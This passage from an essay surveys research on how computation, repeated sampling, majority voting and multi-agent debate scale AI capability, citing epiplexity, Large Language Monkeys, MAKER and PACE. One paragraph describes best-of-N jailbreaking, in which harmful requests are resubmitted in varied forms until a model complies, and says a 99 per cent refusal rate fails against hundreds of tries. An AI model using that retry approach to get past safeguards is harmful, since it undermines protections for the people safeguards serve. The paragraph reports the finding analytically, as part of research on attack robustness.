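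Factoring also comes with a cheap checker, multiplication, so a group of AI systems can make many attempts and keep the right one.

*Complex information arising from random processes* (MaryKaye, 2020) offers AlphaZero as a counterexample to the claim that an unintelligent process can't generate information. Dembski and Marks could reply that the rules and the programmers supplied the information. They would be right by their own accounting, but then their principle doesn't rule out a program that turns a page of rules into superhuman play. If a few hundred bytes are enough for that, we can infer very little about what a modern model, or a group of them, could do from a limit based on the information in its training data.

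### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, that takes limited computing power into account. It is based on the programs that can assign probabilities to some data within a given time limit. Each program's score is its length in bits plus the number of bits needed to write down the data using its predictions. The length of the program with the lowest score is the epiplexity of the data, and the remaining bits in that score are the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is the pattern that an observer with that much computing power can find, and time-bounded entropy is everything that still looks random to it.

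Computation can increase information for an observer with limited computing time. A pseudorandom generator, for example, stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an efficient observer, nearly all of the added length counts as new entropy, although the string's Shannon entropy is no greater than the seed's. The proof relies on the standard but unproved assumption that secure generators exist, and it shows an increase only in apparent randomness, not in knowledge.

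Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A network's loss measures how badly it predicts the data and falls as the network learns. Their rough estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. The area is zero for pure noise, because the loss never falls, and small for a trivial pattern, because the loss drops at once. A large area means the network kept finding new structure for a long time. A more rigorous method trains a second network on data generated by the first and adds up the differences between their predictions. It takes two to ten times as long and usually gives a lower figure, but the two methods rank datasets similarly.

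In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so a rule consists of eight yes-or-no choices, which fit in one byte. They ran three of these rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

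Rule 15 produces repeating patterns, and the models mastered it quickly. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output looked random to them. On rule 54 they kept improving with more computing power, and the estimated epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short and ran for the same number of steps, and in each case the first row completely determines the last. Shannon's measure therefore can't distinguish the rules, even though they differ greatly for a learner with limited computing power.

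A follow-up experiment on rule 54 resembles the comparison between AlphaZero and exhaustive search. Finzi and colleagues let some models write out intermediate rows before the final one. With little computing power, these models did worse than those that produced the final row directly. Above a certain threshold of computing power, they suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the models had probably learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. A learner needs rich knowledge of the patterns only while it lacks the computing power to simulate them.

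High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful. Finzi and colleagues tested this with records of human chess games in two formats. The first listed the moves and then the final position, and the second put the final position first. Both contain the same Shannon information, but working out the moves from the final position is harder, and the second format had higher epiplexity. After further training, models trained on the second format were about as good at chess puzzles as the others and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

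These results support the general explanation, but they don't show how much structure self-play can create. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero but don't measure its epiplexity. They prove that epiplexity can grow without limit, but they guarantee only logarithmic growth, which they call very modest. AlphaZero itself is still the main evidence that computation can produce a great deal of useful structure from very little input.

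### When one more bit settles the question

Even for an observer with unlimited computing power, the data processing inequality doesn't imply the objection's further claim that extra input can't bring a more than proportional gain.

Suppose we toss three fair coins and record each as 0 or 1. Let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if an odd number of the coins show 1 and 0 otherwise. Seeing the first coin, or even the first two, gives us no information about Y, because the third is equally likely to make the count odd or even. Seeing the third coin as well determines Y, so the three coins add 0, 0 and 1 bit of information in turn.

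The inequality holds because the total never exceeds one bit, Y's initial uncertainty. It limits the total but not how the gains arrive. No particular coin deserves the credit, since whichever comes last appears to supply the whole bit.

Evidence often combines in this way, though less neatly. Ought's judges couldn't tell from any short quotation that a film's characters were adults, but a reader of the whole review could. A system that can consider all the relevant pieces together may therefore succeed where one that sees most of them fails completely. Messages between agents can bring the pieces together, but by the same inequality, no message can carry more information about the question than its sender had.

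More memory can produce a similar jump by making an infeasible task easy. Suppose a learner has to identify a secret subset of n positions. Each example gives a random string of n bits and whether the number of 1s in the secret positions is odd or even. A learner that can store slightly more than n examples can solve them together as a set of equations, which takes about n² bits of memory, or about 125 kilobytes for n = 1,000. Finzi and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Ran Raz that a learner whose memory grows more slowly than n² needs exponentially many examples.

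For ordinary text, the returns from more data seem to diminish. Finzi and colleagues use published measurements of how language models improve with size and data to estimate the epiplexity, or learnable structure, of large datasets. Their formula for text implies that, with unlimited computing power, this structure grows roughly as the 0.715th power of the amount of data, so ten times as much text would yield about five times as much structure. That is an average over a large, varied collection, and it is a poor guide to what happens when the last fact needed to answer a particular question becomes available.

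### Facts that no computation can supply

The objection does hold for facts that the data don't determine. Commenters on the forum post *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* compared two tasks that Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed as tests of a perfect text predictor. In one, the model sees a hash, a scrambled code computed from a text, and has to produce the text. This may take astronomical computation, but the hash narrows down the answer and anyone can check a guess. In the other, a model that has read scientific papers up to 2010 has to write the papers of 2020. One commenter objected that some of those papers describe newly discovered bacteria, whose properties nobody could work out from earlier papers or first principles.

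Another commenter replied with the example of Charles Darwin, who saw an orchid of an unusual shape and correctly predicted that a moth with a very long proboscis existed. People can overlook what their data already imply, so it is hard to know in advance which facts need a new observation. But Darwin could not have predicted the moth without the orchid or other evidence of it, however long he thought.

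AlphaZero never faced this problem, because the rules let it simulate chess perfectly and produce as many games as it needed. Language models can also train on their own output, but they seldom have a check as reliable as the rules of chess. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) reports that a model improved this way without any training data, especially at conversation. According to the paper, improvement without a reliable check will probably be limited by the judgment of the model that scores the answers and by what people already know about the physical world. It suggests that AI could get past the second limit by collecting its own observations.

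The first limit may matter sooner. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) doubts that language models will soon improve themselves without limit, but it accepts that conservation of information only sets a ceiling and doesn't determine which methods work below it. It argues that a self-improving system must test its proposals by something other than their resemblance to what it already produces. AlphaZero's test was the result of the game. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that a model could learn new facts about a set of documents from synthetic text while its general ability to predict text stayed the same. It then introduces a method for improving that ability with the model's own synthetic text and no stronger teacher.

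In an online debate about self-improving AI, one participant argued that unlimited computing power without new data would gain very little. They assumed that returns on any task grow only with the logarithm of effort. In an example whose numbers they admitted were invented, an AI might write code that runs 10 per cent faster than the best human code, and infinite computing power might raise that to 11 per cent. They also argued that even an infinitely intelligent machine couldn't design molecular nanotechnology from existing data, because many slightly different laws of physics would fit all our observations.

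Their opponent accepted that returns diminish but asked why the same argument hadn't applied to Go programs, which passed quickly through the human range. AlphaZero supports this reply, since it went from random chess to beating Stockfish in four hours. The opponent added that the data may set a limit far above human ability, and that a limit on one task, such as how fast a sorting program can run, doesn't limit everything else. Software was also a poor example, because a computer can run a program to see whether it is correct and how long it takes, so extra computing power produces the missing evidence.

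The sceptic's case is much stronger in biology. They pointed out that nobody has collected most of the data needed to predict, for example, how long a new virus would survive in the air, and that published papers leave out many failed experiments. They proposed large robotic laboratories that would repeat the work and keep all the results. An AI might need fewer experiments because it chose them far better than people, but it would still have to wait for the cells to grow.

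## Many tries at one problem: sampling, voting and a million-step puzzle

AlphaZero could learn from millions of games because the rules of chess determined who had won each one. Many tries can also help a language model when a checker is available. A user gives the model the same problem many times and keeps any answer that passes. The answers can differ because the model picks its words partly at random.

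### Many tries and a checker

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each try has a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 100 tries will succeed about 63 per cent of the time, and at least one of 500 about 99 per cent of the time. The second hundred tries add only 23 percentage points. If each try has no chance of success, more tries don't help. Repeated sampling can make a weak model much more useful, but it can't produce a qualitatively new capability in the strict sense, because it only gives one component more tries.

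Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 tries at problems in mathematics and programming. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from public software projects, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent with one try and 56 per cent with 250 tries. The best system at the time solved 43 per cent with one try. The projects' own software tests checked the solutions, which is generous because a programmer with a new bug often has no test that would confirm the fix.

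Many tries with a cheap model can also cost less than one try with an expensive model. Five tries with DeepSeek solved 29.6 per cent of the issues for about $11, while a single try with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 per cent for $51. The better choice depends on the task. When Brown and colleagues held computing power fixed, a small Llama model with more tries beat a model almost nine times its size on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger model almost always did better on programming contests.

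None of the eight models in an older family called Pythia solved any of the contest problems, even with 10,000 tries at each. This suggests that p was probably below about 0.03 per cent on each problem, though it could still have been above zero.

The scores are out of date, because models have improved greatly since 2024, but later work has explained why they rose as they did with more tries. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02 per cent of the contest problems with one try and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. If its chance had been 0.02 per cent per try on every problem, it would have solved about 86 per cent of them in 10,000 tries, so it must have had a much better chance on a few problems and almost none on the rest.

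Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out the effect of this unevenness in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. On any single problem, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially as the number of tries grows. Across a whole set of problems, the unsolved share can shrink much more slowly, because the easy problems are soon solved and only the hard ones remain. If the problems' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share still unsolved after k tries is 1/(k + 1). That is 10 per cent after 9 tries and 1 per cent after 99, so each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many tries.

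The same mathematics applies to attacks on AI models. Schaeffer and colleagues also analysed 159 harmful requests that researchers had put to several models repeatedly, in varied forms, until a model complied. Here the attacker does the checking, since he can see whether he got what he wanted. A model that refuses 99 per cent of the time offers little protection against an attacker with 500 independent tries.

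### Votes without a checker

Many questions have no checker, so the usual approach is to take the most common answer. The mathematician Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that this works very well if the voters are independent and each is right more than half the time. With 101 such voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But voting also amplifies a tendency to be wrong, so if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time.

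Condorcet's calculation allows only one wrong answer, so it underestimates how well voting works on open questions. Ferreira (2026), in *Cognitive Cells*, measured voting among copies of two small models and found that it could do better than the calculation predicts, because the mistakes were scattered over many wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10 per cent of the time. The right answer will win a vote among many copies, even though the model is usually wrong. If the model instead gives one wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, that answer will win.

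Once there are enough votes to identify the answer a model gives most often, further votes change nothing. Brown and colleagues saw this when they tested a small Llama model on a set of competition-style mathematics problems. With 100 tries, the model produced at least one right answer on 82.9 per cent of the problems, and with 10,000 tries it did so on 98.4 per cent. They then tried to pick out the right answers without an answer key, using either a majority vote or a second model trained to score answers. The largest improvement from the extra tries with either method was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent of problems.

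So on more than half the problems, the model produced the right answer at least once and the selection method discarded it. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, because only the final answer counted. Even so, the gap shows how many more right answers a reliable checker can pick out than a vote can.

### When copies make the same mistakes

Copies that answer separately can't influence one another, but if one copy gets a question wrong, the others probably will too. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time on 60 questions out of 100. On the other 40, it is right 15 per cent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 60 per cent, the same as that of Condorcet's voters. But 101 copies voting together will get almost all of the 60 questions right and almost all of the 40 wrong, so they will score about 60 per cent, no better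 than one copy's average.

Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the voters' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The average of n independent votes has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where p is each voter's accuracy. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because each vote partly repeats the n − 1 others. The n votes are then worth only as much as

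n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, a hundred copies count as about five voters, and even a million copies can't count as more than five. Five independent voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time reach only 68 per cent together. In the example with 100 questions, ρ is about 0.56 and no number of copies is worth more than 1.8 voters.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured the effective size of teams of up to 30 agents. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann's rope-pulling experiments, published in 1913, in which people pulled less hard on average as their group grew. The paper allows the correlation to change with team size N, according to the rule ρ = cN⁻ᵝ. The effective team size is then

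N / (1 + c(N − 1)N⁻ᵝ).

The number c sets how similar the agents' answers are, and β sets how quickly that similarity falls as the team grows. If β is zero, the effective size cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more and more slowly. It grows in proportion to the number of agents only if β is at least 1.

Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The agents answered 922 hard multiple-choice questions from two tests, MMLU-Hard and GPQA, and 1,017 arithmetic word problems from a third, GSM-Hard. Each agent answered alone, revised its answer twice and then voted. In the debate condition, agents saw one another's answers before revising. In the self-correction condition, each saw only its own earlier answer. A third group saw answers to unrelated questions, as a kind of placebo.

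| Test | Identical agents, debate | Identical agents, self-correction | Three model families, debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Hard | c = 0.85, β = 0 (limit 1.2) | c = 0.84, β = 0.01 | c = 0.54, β = 0 (limit 1.9) |
| GPQA | c = 0.81, β = 0 (limit 1.2) | c = 0.78, β = 0.01 | c = 0.56, β = 0 (limit 1.8) |
| GSM-Hard | c = 0.57, β = 0.01 (limit about 1.8) | c = 0.34, β = 0.25 | c = 0.35, β = 0 (limit 2.9) |

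Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted the formula to Qwen teams of two, three and five agents, and its predictions for teams of 7 to 30 were off by only 5.5 per cent on average. It was less accurate for mixed teams. On MMLU-Hard, 30 agents from three model families had a measured effective size of only 1.34, compared with 1.12 for identical agents, so the limit of 1.9 in the table looks too high.

On the word problems, debate made the answers much more alike. Thirty self-correcting agents gave the equivalent of about six different answers, and thirty debaters fewer than two. But most of the self-correcting agents' extra variety was in different wrong answers. When the paper scored each answer only as right or wrong, β was close to zero in every condition and no team was worth more than about 1.4 independent voters.

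Debate was no more accurate than self-correction either. Accuracy on the word problems rose from about 10 per cent in the first round to 26 per cent with debate and 28 per cent with self-correction. The paper attributes the improvement to agents taking a second look at the problem, not to learning from one another. However, the prompt told agents to answer before giving their reasoning, so a second look may have helped them more than it would help a model that reasons first. Ferreira likewise found that debate, a shared message board and passing an answer along a chain for revision didn't beat plain voting at the same cost.

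A small effective team size isn't always a bad sign, because agents that always agree on the right answer also count as one voter. A version of Qwen3-8B that reasons at length scored 87 per cent on MMLU-Hard when working alone, and five copies debating together had an effective size of 1.02. The copies mostly agreed because most of their answers were right. The measure shows how much a vote could still improve the answer, and that amount shrinks as models get better.

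### What mixing models adds

Different models should make different mistakes, so a mixed team should provide more independent votes than the same number of copies of one model. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, tested this with three small open models on seven sets of questions. They varied both the models and their personas, which are instructions such as "You are a careful logician".

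They also proposed a measure of variety, K*, that needs no answer key. A separate program turns each agent's output into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarities between all pairs of vectors form a table, and its eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1, show how the outputs are spread over different directions. If the scaled eigenvalues are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then

K* = 2ᴴ, where H = −Σ λ log₂ λ.

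Four paraphrases of one argument have a K* close to 1, and four completely unrelated texts have a K* of 4.

The table gives the results for voting. The last two columns are for ARC, a set of science questions.

| Team | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy at any size | K* on ARC | Accuracy on ARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical agents | 16 | 65.5% | 1.20 | 81.3% |
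| Different personas | 8 | 66.0% | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Different models | 4 | 71.5% | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 76.9% | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Personas alone raised K* far more than mixing models did, but barely improved accuracy. An agent told to be a logician writes differently from one told to be a mathematician, but if both run on the same model, they will often make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that K* measures variety of meaning, whether or not that variety helps with the task.

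Their most striking claim is that two diverse agents can match sixteen identical ones. Voting can't explain this if ties are broken at random. When two voters agree, they give the answer either would have given alone, and when they disagree, one of their answers is chosen at random, so on average the pair is exactly as accurate as one member picked at random. The pair must have gained from its particular models and personas, or from the way it settled ties. The score for identical agents is also an average over the three models, including the weakest, so the comparison doesn't show that a mixture beats sixteen copies of the best model.

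The trend with team size is better evidence that diversity helps. Teams of identical agents levelled off at about four agents, while diverse teams kept improving up to about eight, which is still a small team.

### Why long tasks fail

The results so far concern single questions. Many useful jobs consist of hundreds of steps in which one mistake spoils everything that follows. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. The length at which it has an even chance of success is

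ln 0.5 / ln p, or roughly 0.69 / (1 − p).

At 99 per cent accuracy per step this is about 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent about 693. On a test of single steps, the model's score would improve by less than one percentage point, although the model can now do a task ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

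The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one. Sinha and colleagues tested how models behave in practice with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a hundred common words. On each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first addition right almost every time, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting all of the first 15 turns right.

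Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because of the models' own earlier mistakes. When the researchers inserted more wrong totals into the record of the conversation, the models made more mistakes on the hundredth turn. Language models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely. Larger models handled long records better, but not records full of errors.

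Qwen3 models trained to reason before each answer didn't have this problem, but ordinary models still had it when told to write out their steps. Written reasoning did let models do far more in a single answer. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 per cent accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. Without written reasoning, even very large models failed beyond about six numbers.

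Voting was a poor substitute for reasoning. The researchers gave a model called Gemma3-12B the same number of tokens either to write out its reasoning or to produce many short answers and vote on them. Voting did only slightly better than a single short answer. Adding numbers has to be done in sequence, because each total depends on the one before. Copies that guess the total without working it out will often be wrong, and voting can't correct their errors.

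### A million moves without a mistake

Voting works much better when each vote concerns a step that the model can already do. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (at most 63 moves) but almost always failed with more. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which need 1,048,575 moves.

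The system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a language model for every move. The call receives the current position, the previous move and a description of the strategy, and returns the next move and the position that results. MAKER repeats the call independently until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then passes the winning position to the next step. No call includes the full history of the puzzle, so a record of past mistakes can't lead the model to make more.

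If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong rival, each vote for the right answer multiplies the odds in its favour by p/(1 − p). An answer with a lead of k votes is therefore right with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If one call in a thousand is wrong, accepting a move only when it leads by two votes cuts the error rate to about one in a million. Requiring a three-vote lead cuts it to about one in a billion. The chance of finishing all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake is about 35 per cent with a two-vote lead and 99.9 per cent with a three-vote lead. With only one call per move, it is effectively zero.

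For a task of s steps, the expected cost is approximately

c × s × k / (v(2p − 1)),

where c is the price of a call and v is the share of responses that the system accepts. The lead k has to grow only with the logarithm of s. A task a thousand times longer would need a lead of four votes instead of three, so it would cost about 1,333 times as much.

The calculation works only because the steps are small. If each call had to make m moves, two calls would agree only when all m moves matched, and the cost would grow by a factor of 1/pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the chance that a single move is correct. With one mistake per thousand moves, the whole job would cost about 22,000 times as much with 10,000-move calls as with single-move calls.

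Meyerson and colleagues ran the system with GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model without extended reasoning, and accepted a move once it led by three votes. The system solved the puzzle without a mistake. The first three votes settled the vast majority of moves, but one move took 18 rounds.

Correlated mistakes were still a danger. If mistakes had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two moves in the whole puzzle, but without a filter this happened much more often. The system therefore threw out any response longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10 per cent of the time, because the model tended to give long responses once its reasoning had gone wrong.

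The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the puzzle into single moves to separate carrying out a plan from inventing one. They also kept the models from using other software, and acknowledge that a short computer program can solve the puzzle. They describe the result as a "multi-agent advantage", a solution that a single agent can't reach. That is true if a single agent means one long call that writes out every move. But every call in MAKER uses the same model, and one agent that saved the puzzle's position to a file could make the same calls and count the votes itself. The experiment therefore shows a very large gain in reliability but no qualitatively new capability.

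The returns on extra votes per step are nevertheless clearly superlinear. With one mistake per thousand steps, the system has an even chance of completing a task of 693 steps without voting, about 690,000 steps if the winning answer must lead by two votes, and about 690 million if it must lead by three. Each extra vote per step therefore makes the feasible task roughly a thousand times longer. Returns on total spending are slightly less than proportional, because a longer task needs more steps as well as more votes per step, so total cost grows slightly faster than the task's length.

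This rapid growth is in the length of a task, not its difficulty. The last move of the 20-disk puzzle is no harder than the first. The returns also depend on somebody knowing how to divide the task, on the right answer being the most common one at every step, and on mistakes being close to independent. If the model's most common answer at even one step were wrong, the whole run would fail, and more votes would make that answer more likely to win.

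Working out how to divide a problem into small pieces is usually the hard part. Meyerson and colleagues began to automate this step, using the multiplication of large numbers as a test. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem in two, others voted on the proposals, and the splitting continued until the pieces were small enough to solve. They call the early results promising, but arithmetic already has rules for breaking up a multiplication, and nobody has such rules for most research problems.

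## A team of agents against one agent with the same budget

Besides voting, agents in a team can divide a job, read one another's drafts and argue about them. People who build such teams often report that they beat a single model. But five agents that talk for three rounds make about fifteen model calls, while the single model may have made only one. Extra calls raise accuracy even when the agents never communicate, as in voting, so we can't tell from such a comparison whether the teamwork helped.

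### How much of the gain comes from teamwork

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, splits a team's apparent gain into two parts. Let p(team) be the team's accuracy and p(single) the accuracy of one run of the same model. Let f(B) be the best accuracy anyone could get from the team's budget, B, without communication. The model may think for longer, or answer many times and vote, but no line of reasoning may read another. Then

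p(team) − p(single) = [p(team) − f(B)] + [f(B) − p(single)].

The first bracket is the coordination effect and the second is the effect of extra compute. The equation is always true, because f(B) cancels out. It shows what a researcher has to estimate before crediting the teamwork. Nobody knows f(B) exactly, since it covers every possible way of spending the budget, but any measured result without communication gives a minimum for it.

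Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses figures from a 2025 study by Choi, Zhu and Li to separate the effect of coordination from that of extra compute. Averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a set of questions, a single run was right 67.0 per cent of the time, a majority vote among five separate answers 74.7 per cent, and five agents that debated 71.5 per cent. Extra compute therefore added about 7.6 percentage points and coordination took away about 3.1, so debate gained 4.5 points over a single run.

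The five answers in the vote were the debaters' first-round answers, so everything the agents did after that round used more compute and made the result worse. A better use of the debate's full budget might have scored even higher than the vote, so −3.1 points is the most favourable estimate of the effect of coordination.

If a single agent matches a team while using no more compute, the teamwork added nothing. To show that teamwork helped, the team has to beat a single agent that used at least as much compute. Counting calls understates the compute a debate uses, because the agents also have to read each other's answers. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, five agents gave 15 answers over three rounds, but the debate used as many tokens as about 22 separate answers.

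PACE also audits nine published studies with 516 team configurations. Teams beat a single run in 123 comparisons where the study also reported a vote, but in 53 of those they did not beat the vote. Across all comparisons with a vote or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average and did not beat the alternative 74 per cent of the time. The average deficit was 5.1 points against votes and 1.2 points in the two studies that matched budgets.

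These averages don't tell us how often teams fail in general. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi didn't select them at random. The finding that so many wins disappeared against a better opponent is more informative, because it comes from the same teams on the same questions.

Simple arithmetic explains how debate can make a good group worse. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability a, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right, one round changes that share by

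(1 − p)a − pb,

which is negative whenever p is greater than a/(a + b). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a round of debate lifts a group from 50 to 55 per cent but drops another from 80 to 76 per cent. The stronger group loses because it has more right answers to abandon and fewer wrong ones to fix. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same however many of an agent's peers are right, which real agents are unlikely to satisfy exactly.

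Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested debate on 250 hard multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The debaters were right 56.7 per cent of the time. A vote among 16 separate answers used fewer tokens and was right 58.1 per cent of the time, a difference well within chance. But the debaters ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4 per cent of the questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five separate answers. Debate would therefore much more often mislead a user who treats agreement among agents as a sign of reliability.

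### An argument that one agent is enough

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect results like these. Its argument uses the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data can't add information about an unknown. The messages that agents in a team pass on are derived from everything that a single agent has read and worked out, so they can't contain more information about the right answer than the single agent already has.

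An imitation argument connects information to accuracy. Whatever rule a team uses to get an answer from M, a single agent that has C could write out the same messages, apply the same rule and be right just as often. The lowest error rate a single agent can reach is therefore no higher than the team's.

The proof is correct, but it compares the best possible use of C with the best possible use of M. A real model may overlook a fact in the middle of a long document. The proof, like the inequality itself, also ignores limits on computing power. A model with little time to think may do far better with one relevant sentence than with the whole document. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a similar proof and stresses that it doesn't settle whether debate or voting performs better with the same budget.

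Tran and Kiela point out that a single agent may use its context imperfectly and so, in effect, work from a damaged version of C. The inequality then no longer guarantees that it does as well as a team whose messages draw on the undamaged version. They therefore predicted that one agent would do better when it could use its context well, and that teams would catch up as the context got worse.

The experiments used four models: Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from two sets, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and required several facts in sequence. For example, to say where a film's director was born, a model must first identify the director. From MuSiQue, the experiments used only questions with four such steps.

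The study compared the single agent with five kinds of team. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps and each worker passed its result to the next. In the other four, the agents worked on separate subquestions at once, took roles such as fact extractor and sceptic, debated in pairs, or answered independently and let a judge choose. Each team had the same total budget of thinking tokens as the single agent. Thinking tokens are those a model generates while reasoning before it answers, so reading one another's messages did not count towards a team's budget.

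The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models and both sets of questions. It leaves out the team with separate subquestions, which never scored highest among the teams.

| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential team | Team with roles | Debate | Independent answers and a judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
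| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

Tran and Kiela discount the first row because 100 tokens are too few for any useful reasoning. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent has the best average, but its lead over the best team falls from 3 points at 1,000 tokens to 0.3 points at 10,000. By then the single agent had stopped improving, while most of the teams, which had to split their tokens among several workers, were still catching up. The paper's title is therefore too strong for large budgets, where a single agent is about as accurate as a good team but needs fewer tokens to get there.

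Debate beat a single agent even with the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 5,000 tokens, it answered 47.0 per cent of the MuSiQue questions correctly with debate and 41.9 per cent alone. But telling the single agent to consider the question's possible meanings before answering raised its score to 45.5 per cent, which closed most of the gap.

The single agent and the team had the same token limit but used different amounts. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash used 260 alone and 530 as a sequential team, by the researchers' approximate count. It still did better alone, answering 33 per cent of questions correctly, against 29 per cent as a team.

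However, the two systems solved partly different questions. Of 1,175 questions, the single agent solved 124 that the team missed, and the team solved 72 that the single agent missed. Anyone with a perfect checker could have run both and scored 39 per cent. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. This sometimes turned up an answer that the single agent never considered and sometimes led the team away from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent solved, the team had written down the right answer and then reported a different one.

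To test their prediction about context, Tran and Kiela damaged the text that Qwen3-30B worked from. When they masked 30 per cent of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, the single agent still led. At 50 per cent the two systems were close, and at 70 per cent the sequential team won, most clearly with random tokens. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics never gave the team a clear lead. Adding irrelevant sentences is probably the closest of the four tests to what an agent meets in ordinary work.

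The reversal shows that the assumption that an agent uses its context perfectly matters, although the reversal appeared only when the text was extremely damaged. Both systems seem to have read the same damaged text. If so, the team had no extra information and won because it handled bad information better. A theorem about information alone could not have predicted that result.

### Financial analysis and Minecraft recipes

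Questions with short answers may be a poor test of teamwork, because there is little work to divide. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT (2025) compared teams on longer jobs that involve tools such as web search. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the revised version of the paper covers 260 combinations of a model, a set of tasks and a way of organising the agents.

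Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. Another kind of team had a coordinator that assigned the work and checked the results. Decentralised teams discussed the task as equals, and hybrid teams had both a coordinator and discussion. Every system had the same tools and prompts, and the single agent got more rounds of work to compensate for working alone. The budgets were small, averaging about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

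The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change with two of the team designs.

| Task | One agent | Independent team | Team with a coordinator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
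| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

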